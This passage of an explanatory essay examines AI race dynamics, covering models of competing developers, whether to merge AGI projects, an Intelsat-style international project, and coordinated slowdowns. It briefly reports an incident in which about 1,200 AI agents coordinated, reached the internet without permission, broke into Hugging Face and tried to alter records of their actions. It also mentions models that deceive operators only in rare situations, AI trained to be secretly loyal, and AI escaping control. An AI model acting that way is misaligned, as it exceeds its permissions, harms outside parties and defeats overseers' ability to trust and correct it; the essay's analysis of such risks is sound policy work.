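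The model is better for seeing which changes raise the risk than for estimating its size, because the result depends on μ and *e*, which nobody can measure for AI. With five groups and no information, for example, the risk falls from 60% to 20% if *e* is 0.5 instead of 1, and to zero if *e* stays at 1 but μ is 5.

### When five groups are safer than two

Adding groups sometimes makes the race safer. When *e* is 0.5, μ is 5 and each group knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two groups and 1.3% with five.

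In this case a group cuts corners only if its capability is below *T*, which is 1.5 with two groups and 3 with five. Any single group is therefore more likely to cut corners in the larger race. But the most capable group wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every group is below *T*. That happens 9% of the time with two groups (0.3²) and 7.8% of the time with five (0.6⁵). When it does happen, the best of five groups is usually closer to *T* than the best of two, so the average risk is one sixth with five groups and one third with two. Multiplying the chance that the winner cuts corners by this average risk gives the 3.0% for two groups and the 1.3% for five.

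The exception holds only if the groups don't know one another's capabilities. If they did, the risk would be about 10% with two groups and 22% with five. Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting up groups would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new groups somehow forgot how capable the others were.

### If the winner doesn't take everything

The most questionable assumption is that one group wins and only how careful that group is matters. This fits a fast takeoff, which the leader may finish before its rival begins. In a takeoff lasting years, several groups would have dangerous systems at the same time, and a careless group in third place could still cause a disaster.

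Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to two states whose safety levels both matter. The winner's safety has weight γ (gamma) and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. If no state knows any capability and the higher score always wins, each chooses

*s* = μ × [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*)]/(2*e*)

With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, giving the loser's safety equal weight lowers *s* from 1 to 0.5 and raises the risk from zero to 50%. A state's precautions then provide only half the protection when it wins. They also help when it loses, but a state that sees its rival's win as a disaster gains nothing from that. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), linked γ to the course of AI progress. A sudden discovery that gives one group transformative AI would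 put γ close to 1, while gradual progress would leave even the losers with powerful systems and make their safety count almost as much as the winner's.

A slow takeoff therefore doesn't automatically make the race safer. But it probably also makes losing less bad, because the runner-up can keep developing AI, sell it and defend itself. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the same example, both states return to complete safety. Whether a slow takeoff helps depends on which change is larger.

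Groups may also race hard even when a head start makes winning only somewhat more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a takeoff model in which three companies compete for a main commercial prize worth half of the total value at stake. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Each company has something to lose in a catastrophe but ignores what the others would lose.

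| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a head start worth half as much | 29 months | 49% |

The row for three companies is an assumption. Gan took both of its figures from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the value of a head start so that three companies would race at that speed. The other rows show how the race would change with a different number of companies. Gan calculated them by assuming that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many companies there are. When Gan instead gave every company a fixed danger of its own, adding companies could make each of them slow down, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

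Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion for an industry with a fixed pool of resources. When more companies divide the pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is consistent with executives warning about AI while building it, although they may simply believe that their own company would be more careful than its rivals.

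In that model, limiting resources such as chips isn't always safer. With few companies, giving each one more resources can lower the risk, because a company with enough for both speed and safety puts more into each. With many companies, the extra resources raise the risk.

### Near and distant prizes

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how groups' behaviour depends on the distance to the finish. In each of the race's many rounds, a group either works safely or skips precautions and works *v* times as fast. A group that skips precautions in every round has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing its winnings. Groups tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

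If the finish is near, the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Two safe groups share it. Two unsafe groups also share it, and get it *v* times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. The groups are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But an unsafe group that races against a safe one takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, safe behaviour spreads only when

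*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all the groups would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. A group can't solve this by starting safely and then copying its rival, because an unsafe rival is already ahead after the first round. This range is wider when more groups compete, because one reckless group can beat all the careful ones.

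When the end of the race is far off, a head start in one round is worth little compared with the earnings from all later rounds. Copying the rival's last move then keeps most groups working safely, even if outsiders seldom detect unsafe work. Han and colleagues concluded that announcing that AGI is near could itself make the race more dangerous. Many forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human researchers within a year or two, so publishing their forecasts could add to the danger.

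The thresholds probably make the race look safer than it is. Stafford and Trager (2022) noted in *The IAEA Solution* that this kind of model relies on failures eliminating unsafe developers. If a disaster also harms careful groups, being careful no longer protects them, and reckless groups are at less of a disadvantage.

### Watching the rival

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, which exaggerates the danger of information. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state's chance of winning is

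1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores, exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. In their main example, making capabilities public raises the risk only when *m* is above about 6. States that learn they are far apart relax, and those that learn they are close cut corners. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the first effect is stronger.

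Races may become more decisive as researchers learn what to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their fission results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Similarly, an AI race would be more decisive if a group could win by adding chips to known methods than if it had to find an unknown algorithm.

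Bad information has made rivals race too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the Americans rapidly built more missiles. By the time they discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is better evidence about why rivals speed up than about accidents, because building more missiles is not the same as neglecting safety.

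Information is more helpful when groups can respond to what they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that can change speed at any time. The danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research progresses. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, each has enough to lose that it holds back without outside enforcement. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other.

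In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its internal AI models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 result was the opposite because each group chose only once, and knowing more about its rivals helped it judge when cutting corners would benefit it. When groups choose repeatedly, that knowledge also lets them respond to a rival's cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. AI companies do choose repeatedly, so the newer model seems closer to their situation, unless takeoff is too short for anyone to respond.

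Greater danger may not make groups more cautious. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe affects every group alike, so it cancels out of each group's decision and they race however large it is. Whether a group holds back depends mainly on whether it thinks doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. If it expects a rival to build the same dangerous system a month later, it has little reason to wait.

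People in a simplified race also responded more to their opponent than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but increased the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

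The findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that AI companies will slow down just because the danger has grown.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might persuade a follower to stop racing by sharing some of its discoveries. Stafford and Trager modelled this bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. In the AI version, the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research and receives other advances that the leader has already tested.

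Paying the follower to stop racing would work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once the follower is too far behind to resume the race, and a follower that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays all at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the follower strong enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. In the model, such bargains can survive even when neither side can fully monitor the other.

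When being first is very valuable, the leader and the follower will agree to share only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower that has almost caught up would rather try to win, and the leader has no reason to share with one that is too far behind to be a threat.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but imperfect. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, although many others relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Some critics believe civilian nuclear assistance helped spread weapons technology. The same problem could be worse for AI, because a better training method for a harmless model may also improve a dangerous one.

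Gan considered complete sharing, in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This calculation doesn't include the extra progress that sharing makes possible for the same amount of work. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so part of the race would remain.

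### Rushed work in structural biology

Scientists who race to publish provide better evidence than a game played for small stakes. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. The field's public database records when each team worked and how well its model fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

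They first used what researchers knew before starting to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Researchers finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

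Structures of important proteins might be of poorer quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded teams whose job was to cover a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of those teams' structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so the teams had less reason to race. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker for these teams, which suggests that competition caused much of it. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

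Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually only by repeating the experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimated the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Competition also brought the first structures sooner, which was useful. The comparison with AI is most worrying where mistakes can't be fixed. A company can retrain a model that gives bad advice, but it may not be able to retrain one that has escaped its control.

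### Competing to be safer

Companies also compete on safety, since customers don't want AI that lies to them or deletes their files. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, argues that the major developers have made real progress on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) while competing hard. It draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought people often learn what is safe only by trying things and finding the faults. On this view, slowing down could delay the discoveries that make AI safer.

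Customers sometimes reward a company for its principles. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* described how Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company stood up to the Pentagon. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a company facing competition may delay releasing its AI to learn from its rivals' mistakes, although a strong advantage from being first can lead it to release too early.

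These incentives are strongest for faults that customers notice. A developer loses sales if its model flatters users or breaks their code. But if the model behaves well in ordinary use and would deceive its operators only in a rare situation, the developer may lose nothing until that situation arises. Safety methods that work on the first kind of fault may also help with the second, but companies have much less commercial reason to check.

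Even visible faults can go unfixed when responsibility is split between companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build products on a shared language model. In its analysis, these businesses generally invest more in safety when they compete, even more than would maximise the industry's profits. But the company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because its customers get part of the benefit. The supplier is usually the one able to prevent a loss of control.

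Better safety methods can also encourage companies to go faster. Gan calculated the effect of making safety research 25% more productive when three companies are racing. If they kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because speed would be less dangerous, they would put more compute into making AI more capable, and the probability would fall only to 66%. This is a reason to expect less from safety research, but it is still worth doing because most of the benefit remains.

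Competition has done least to improve safety at the companies with the weakest safety practices. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, a delay that would cover nearly all of an 18-month takeoff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Having careful companies in the lead is quite reassuring if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the failing grades matter more if any company's AI can.

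Drug companies also compete intensely but rarely win by neglecting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who can refuse a drug, courts that can award huge damages, and patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines. AI developers face much weaker versions of all three. The threat of damages would also do little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that neither it nor the courts would survive, so rules for the most dangerous systems would have to apply before anyone builds them.

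## Merging the research into one project

If the leading groups merged, they would no longer have to hurry to stay ahead of one another. This could remove a major reason for neglecting safety, but whoever ran the joint project would have no competitors to hold them in check.

### Bostrom's case for working together

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom favoured collaboration, preferably starting long before anyone is close to success. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the passage, lists the benefits he expected. Groups that no longer race can spend more on safety, exchange ideas about it, and progress slowly enough to deal with problems as they appear. They also avoid the damage a conflict over AI might cause, and can spread the benefits of AI more evenly.

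A joint project could pool its members' chips and go faster than any of them could alone. Merging therefore doesn't automatically slow progress, and Bostrom's argument requires the project to use its freedom to wait.

Bostrom thought sharing might be easier to agree on than rivals expect, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. Suppose two equally strong groups compete for everything, and the value each gets is the square root of its share. Half of everything is then worth 0.71 to each group, while an even chance of getting it all is worth 0.5. If racing also carries a 20% risk of disaster, that chance is worth 0.4. He warned, however, that future wealth might buy things people never tire of, such as a longer life. If every unit of wealth were equally valuable, half of everything would be worth 0.5, the same as an even chance of getting it all, so sharing would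 be better only because it avoids the risk of disaster.

Groups that don't yet know who will win have similar reasons to accept equal terms, so Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early. He suggested beginning with a "common good principle" that developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Much of that opportunity has passed, because the leading companies now have a rough idea of where they stand, and a company that thinks it is ahead gives up more by sharing equally.

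Bostrom also thought an international project might need extreme security, even almost complete isolation from the world. Miles Brundage objected, in a comment included in the summary, that such secrecy makes less sense if building AI is a long series of small improvements. AI has developed roughly this way so far, with companies learning from each model's users before building the next.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

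In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions.

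When OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's aims in *Our principles* in April 2026, he did not repeat this promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to work at times with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

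But OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in late June. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the company's 2025 restructuring, describes the commitment as still binding. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, also lists it among the provisions that survived.

The promise therefore seems to stand, but it has little practical effect. OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI, which the Charter defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. On recent forecasts, Anthropic could plausibly have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, yet OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI may think it is just as close. It has also come to defend competition between companies. In November 2026, its *People must remain in control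 of the future* argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the company proposed shared limits on AI for developers that stay separate.

Even steps much smaller than a merger have proved difficult. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that the two companies had almost agreed to examine each other's models for dangers. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Competition law is another obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case in which four consumers accuse leading AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. A full merger would face a greater legal problem,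 so it would almost certainly need the US government's support.

### One Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if the government merged Western AGI research into one project. Western companies would stop racing each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson expected the safety benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because regulation could also restrain separate companies, and companies sometimes compete to look more responsible than their rivals.

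A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If it made American research faster, the US would have a bigger lead and could slow down later, when AI would be more dangerous. The table shows how this might work, with invented figures for how long each country needs to reach human-level AI.

| What happens | US | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies stay separate | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
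| They merge and become 1.5 times as fast | 16 months | 30 months | 14 months |
| They merge, and both countries become 1.5 times as fast | 16 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| They merge, but only China becomes faster | 24 months | 20 months | None, China leads by 4 months |

In the second row, the US has 14 months to make human-level AI safe before China reaches the same level. But China still gets there after 30 months, so the merger only moves eight months from before the US reaches human-level AI to after. This helps if researchers learn much more about safety once they can study such systems and use them as assistants, but it does harm if the necessary safety methods take years to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson thought safety work would be particularly valuable once human-level AI exists.

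The third row shows that if both countries speed up by the same factor, the American lead gets shorter. China might well respond to an American merger by merging its own projects. Bureaucracy or Chinese sabotage could also slow the American project down. Even a long lead would disappear if China stole the finished model.

The US might also fail to use the time it had gained. If politicians create a project to beat China, they may find it hard to justify stopping as soon as it is ahead. This seems the weakest part of the plan, because faster early progress is certain to use up preparation time, while the later pause depends on a decision future leaders may not make.

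### Power and security

Hadshar and Davidson were most worried about how much power a single project would have. Separate companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell good models to the public to compete, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. A single project would probably also work closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

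Merging the research into one project could make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country. For example, someone inside the project might train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. With no rival companies, fewer outside experts would be able to discover this.

A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, ban the project from political lobbying, and require it to publish its risk analyses. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that such rules would last. A company with rivals must serve its customers to survive, but the leaders of a monopoly could abandon the rules once they were powerful enough.

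A single project might be more secure, since it would have more money and government protection, and spies would have fewer organisations to break into. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore thought that a single project was more likely to keep dangerous models from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

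They tentatively judged centralisation harmful overall. They expected it to concentrate power greatly without making an AI takeover much less likely, because China would probably race harder in response and good regulation could limit racing at home without a merger. They were very unsure of this, and wrote that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They thought that how well either arrangement is set up matters more than the number of projects.

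Hadshar and Davidson disagreed with the argument that a single project should be supported because it is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of competitors, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can share the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for instance by requiring it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

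### Why one project might still be safer

One argument for merging the research is that each additional project adds another chance of disaster. If every project has an independent 10% chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, the total risk is 10% with one project, 27% with three and 41% with five.

These figures assume that one dangerous AI can do irreparable harm even when other groups have safe AI and try to stop it. If defence is easier than attack, additional safe projects could protect against it. The projects' risks are also unlikely to be independent, because companies that use similar methods tend to make similar mistakes. If a single shared flaw caused the entire 10% risk, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. A merger also reduces risk only if it doesn't make the remaining project too careless. Five projects with a 3% risk each have a combined risk of 14%,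 which is lower than the risk from one project at 20%.

The argument is still a good reason to limit the number of groups building the most dangerous systems, especially if the limit would exclude the least careful groups first. It is a weaker reason to merge a few companies that all take similar precautions.

People's views on centralisation also depend on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger would halve the risk of an AI takeover but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8%, the merger removes four points and adds five, so it does more harm than good. If the takeover risk is 40%, the merger removes 20 points and is clearly worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledged that a higher figure could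 reverse their conclusion.

Security could also reverse the effect of merging. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief only has to break into the least secure company. Hadshar and Davidson thought the US government could protect all the companies, but noted that they themselves were not security experts. A merged project would also have less time to prepare its defences if it developed a dangerous model sooner.

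They also suggested a compromise. A central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would develop and sell products. This would reduce the number of groups training the most dangerous models while keeping competition for customers. But the central project would still have the strongest model before anyone else, so it would need outside supervision.

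### An international project based on Intelsat

One country's control of superintelligence might be less dangerous if other governments could block that country's most important decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill designed a project on this principle in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He based it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the US would run the project day to day, and other countries would influence only a few major decisions.

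The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and large companies could join later. MacAskill divided ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
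| All countries that obey the project's basic rules | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, so the US could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block one.

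The founders' veto is more important than the two-thirds vote. Companies could own shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77, slightly more than two thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but not the founders' veto, so under it the US might be able to make even the major decisions alone.

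Members would also have to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The draft treaty requires the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, a threshold that the project could change as training methods improve. Inspectors would check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. Leading companies already use AI for a large part of their research, so the project would now have to take over or restrict existing models too.

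The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. If rivals' largest runs grew fourfold every year, a threefold advantage would put the project nine or ten months ahead in compute, and a tenfold advantage 20 months ahead. MacAskill accepted that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thought the ability to stop and start was worth more than the lost time. His plan therefore involves the same trade-off as the American merger, though he hoped sharing control would make a dictatorship less likely.

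He expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments might struggle to spend that much on one project, let alone ten times as much, so he wanted the larger runs to start fairly soon.

Half the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If it proved technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These measures are meant to stop the US from taking over the project once the project has AGI. They would work only if the US could neither disable the switches nor secretly copy a decrypted model. If one founder could shut everything down alone, a hacker who gained access to its switch could too.

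### Who would join and who would resist

America's allies have good reason to join a joint project, because otherwise they would probably have no say over superintelligence. The US has less reason, but MacAskill argued that joining would let it share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get first claim on advanced chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips, or to sell the machines to China instead.

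He admitted that such threats seem unlikely now, but expected governments to behave very differently if they believed superintelligence was close. That belief would also give the US more to lose from delay. A president who expected American companies to succeed within a year might refuse to spend months negotiating, and a threat to stop supplying machines for new chip factories would have little effect within that year. The best time to reach an agreement is probably when governments take an intelligence explosion seriously but don't yet know who will win.

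The list of founders also leaves out Taiwan, home of TSMC, the main manufacturer of the most advanced chips. MacAskill left it out to make Chinese membership more likely, and Taiwan could still join later. The project would depend on a supplier whose government had no founding vote.

Many companies would lose their independence. Those that won contracts would get enormous training runs, but the others would have to give up their most valuable research or accept the project's supervision. Companies could buy shares, though this would probably not satisfy a company that thinks it can win the race alone.

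China could join, or it could stay outside and agree not to train the most advanced models. In return, it would get access to some of the project's AI, trade in AI products, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% share set aside for countries that comply would be split equally among them, and half would be split in proportion to population. With about 17% of the world's people, China would get roughly 1% of the project, compared with 52% for the US.

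That is a poor offer for China, whose best models are only months behind. The promise about sovereignty might matter more to China than the money, but nobody could enforce it against members that controlled superintelligence. Forethought recognises that outsiders who fear a project could become a world government might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack its data centres. China would probably need a much larger share, or some way to check what the project was doing, before it considered holding back safer than racing.

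### A national, private or UN-led project

MacAskill tentatively preferred his coalition to three alternatives. The table compares how each might affect pace, safety and power.

| Arrangement | Pace | Safety | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | Fast if the pooled chips outweigh bureaucracy | No racing at home, but China may race harder | One government controls the strongest AI |
| Regulated private companies | Competition keeps progress fast | Depends on how well the rules restrain racing | Divided between several companies |
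| US-led coalition | More money and chips, but more bureaucracy | Potentially a longer lead, but harder to keep secrets | The US dominates, and allies can block some decisions |
| UN-led project | Slow to set up and run | Could end the race with China if it joins | Widest representation, including authoritarian governments |

A national project would be easier to set up than a coalition but would depend heavily on the character of one government. Ackerman supports public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he does not trust a few very rich people with such a dangerous technology. Adam Thierer opposes it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Public ownership does not guarantee public control, since even Vice President Harry Truman knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt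 died.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) favours private companies. Bostrom would let people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies, while the host government regulated the companies and promised not to seize them. A US national project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population outside the US from ownership. Bostrom tentatively found his model attractive, especially if AGI is near, because it uses existing laws and institutions.

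However, wide ownership does not necessarily mean wide control. In Bostrom's example, if 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread. He took no position on whether there should be one company or several, so his model leaves open how to prevent a race.

A UN-led project would represent the most people. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* describes one possible version, an agency supported by the UN, governments and companies that governs the world's only AGI. But the US would have to give up far more power than under MacAskill's plan, and disputes in the UN Security Council could paralyse the project.

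Forethought adds that worldwide voting might not protect democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. This supports including democracies first, although doing so would not reassure China.

A coalition or a UN-led project would need a treaty, and a national project would need the government to take over or merge the existing companies. If takeoff begins in the next year or two, separate companies will probably still be doing the research, because that requires no government action.

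## Slowing down by agreement

Research groups that stay separate could still agree to slow down. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits on AI progress, and in 2026 both companies held back some of their own work. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer, which depends on how people use that time and what else changes in the meantime.

### What extra time could buy

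The main hope is that researchers will find faults while AI is still too weak to do much harm. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate hacking tests. The agents set up a message board to work together, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

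Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models have many of the relevant faults. He believes an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

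Chan and colleagues point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A government that needs two years to set up a regulator would finish during a three-year takeoff but not during a one-year takeoff. Slower progress would also give human researchers a better chance of understanding each model before it helps build the next.

### What delay could cost

A group that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

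People can also keep misusing existing models during a pause. Defenders get the same extra time and may use it well in computer security, where AI helps find and fix flaws. It is harder to say who gains in biology, where defences take longer to deploy.

Chips also accumulate during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose compute doubles every six months. If the company pauses for a year, it resumes with four times the compute, which in the model makes its research twice as fast. The AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. Countries could reduce this danger by limiting chip production or by lifting the restrictions gradually.

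Delay also postpones medical cures and other benefits. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when to build superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. About 60 million people, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Suppose, as a simplification, that superintelligence would either kill everyone or save everyone who lived to see it. A year's delay would then save lives on balance among people now alive if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

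The first year of careful work might easily pass that test, but the twentieth might not. Someone who also values future generations would accept a much longer delay, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a decades-long pause.

### When waiting lowers the risk

Gan divides the danger of losing control of AI into two parts. State hazard comes from running the current model, so it grows with time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, so it grows with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both:

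monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly hazard of running the current model, *k* is the hazard of each unit of capability gained, *v* is the number of units gained per month, and *S* is safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

In an invented example, the steps to superintelligence have a total hazard of 0.2, and running the models along the way adds 0.02 a month.

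| Path | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.4 | 33% |
| 20 months, and safety research achieves nothing | 0.6 | 45% |
| 20 months, and safety research halves the total hazard | 0.3 | 26% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the slower path is more dangerous. The company takes all the same steps and spends longer running dangerous models.

Like Gan's racing model, the main scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's figures of an 18-month takeoff and a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start lowers that probability to 40%, the figure the AI Futures Project gave for a system of capped risk. The model therefore assumes the fall to 40%, but it can show how the value of a pause depends on its timing.

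A short pause lowers the total risk if

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of the current model

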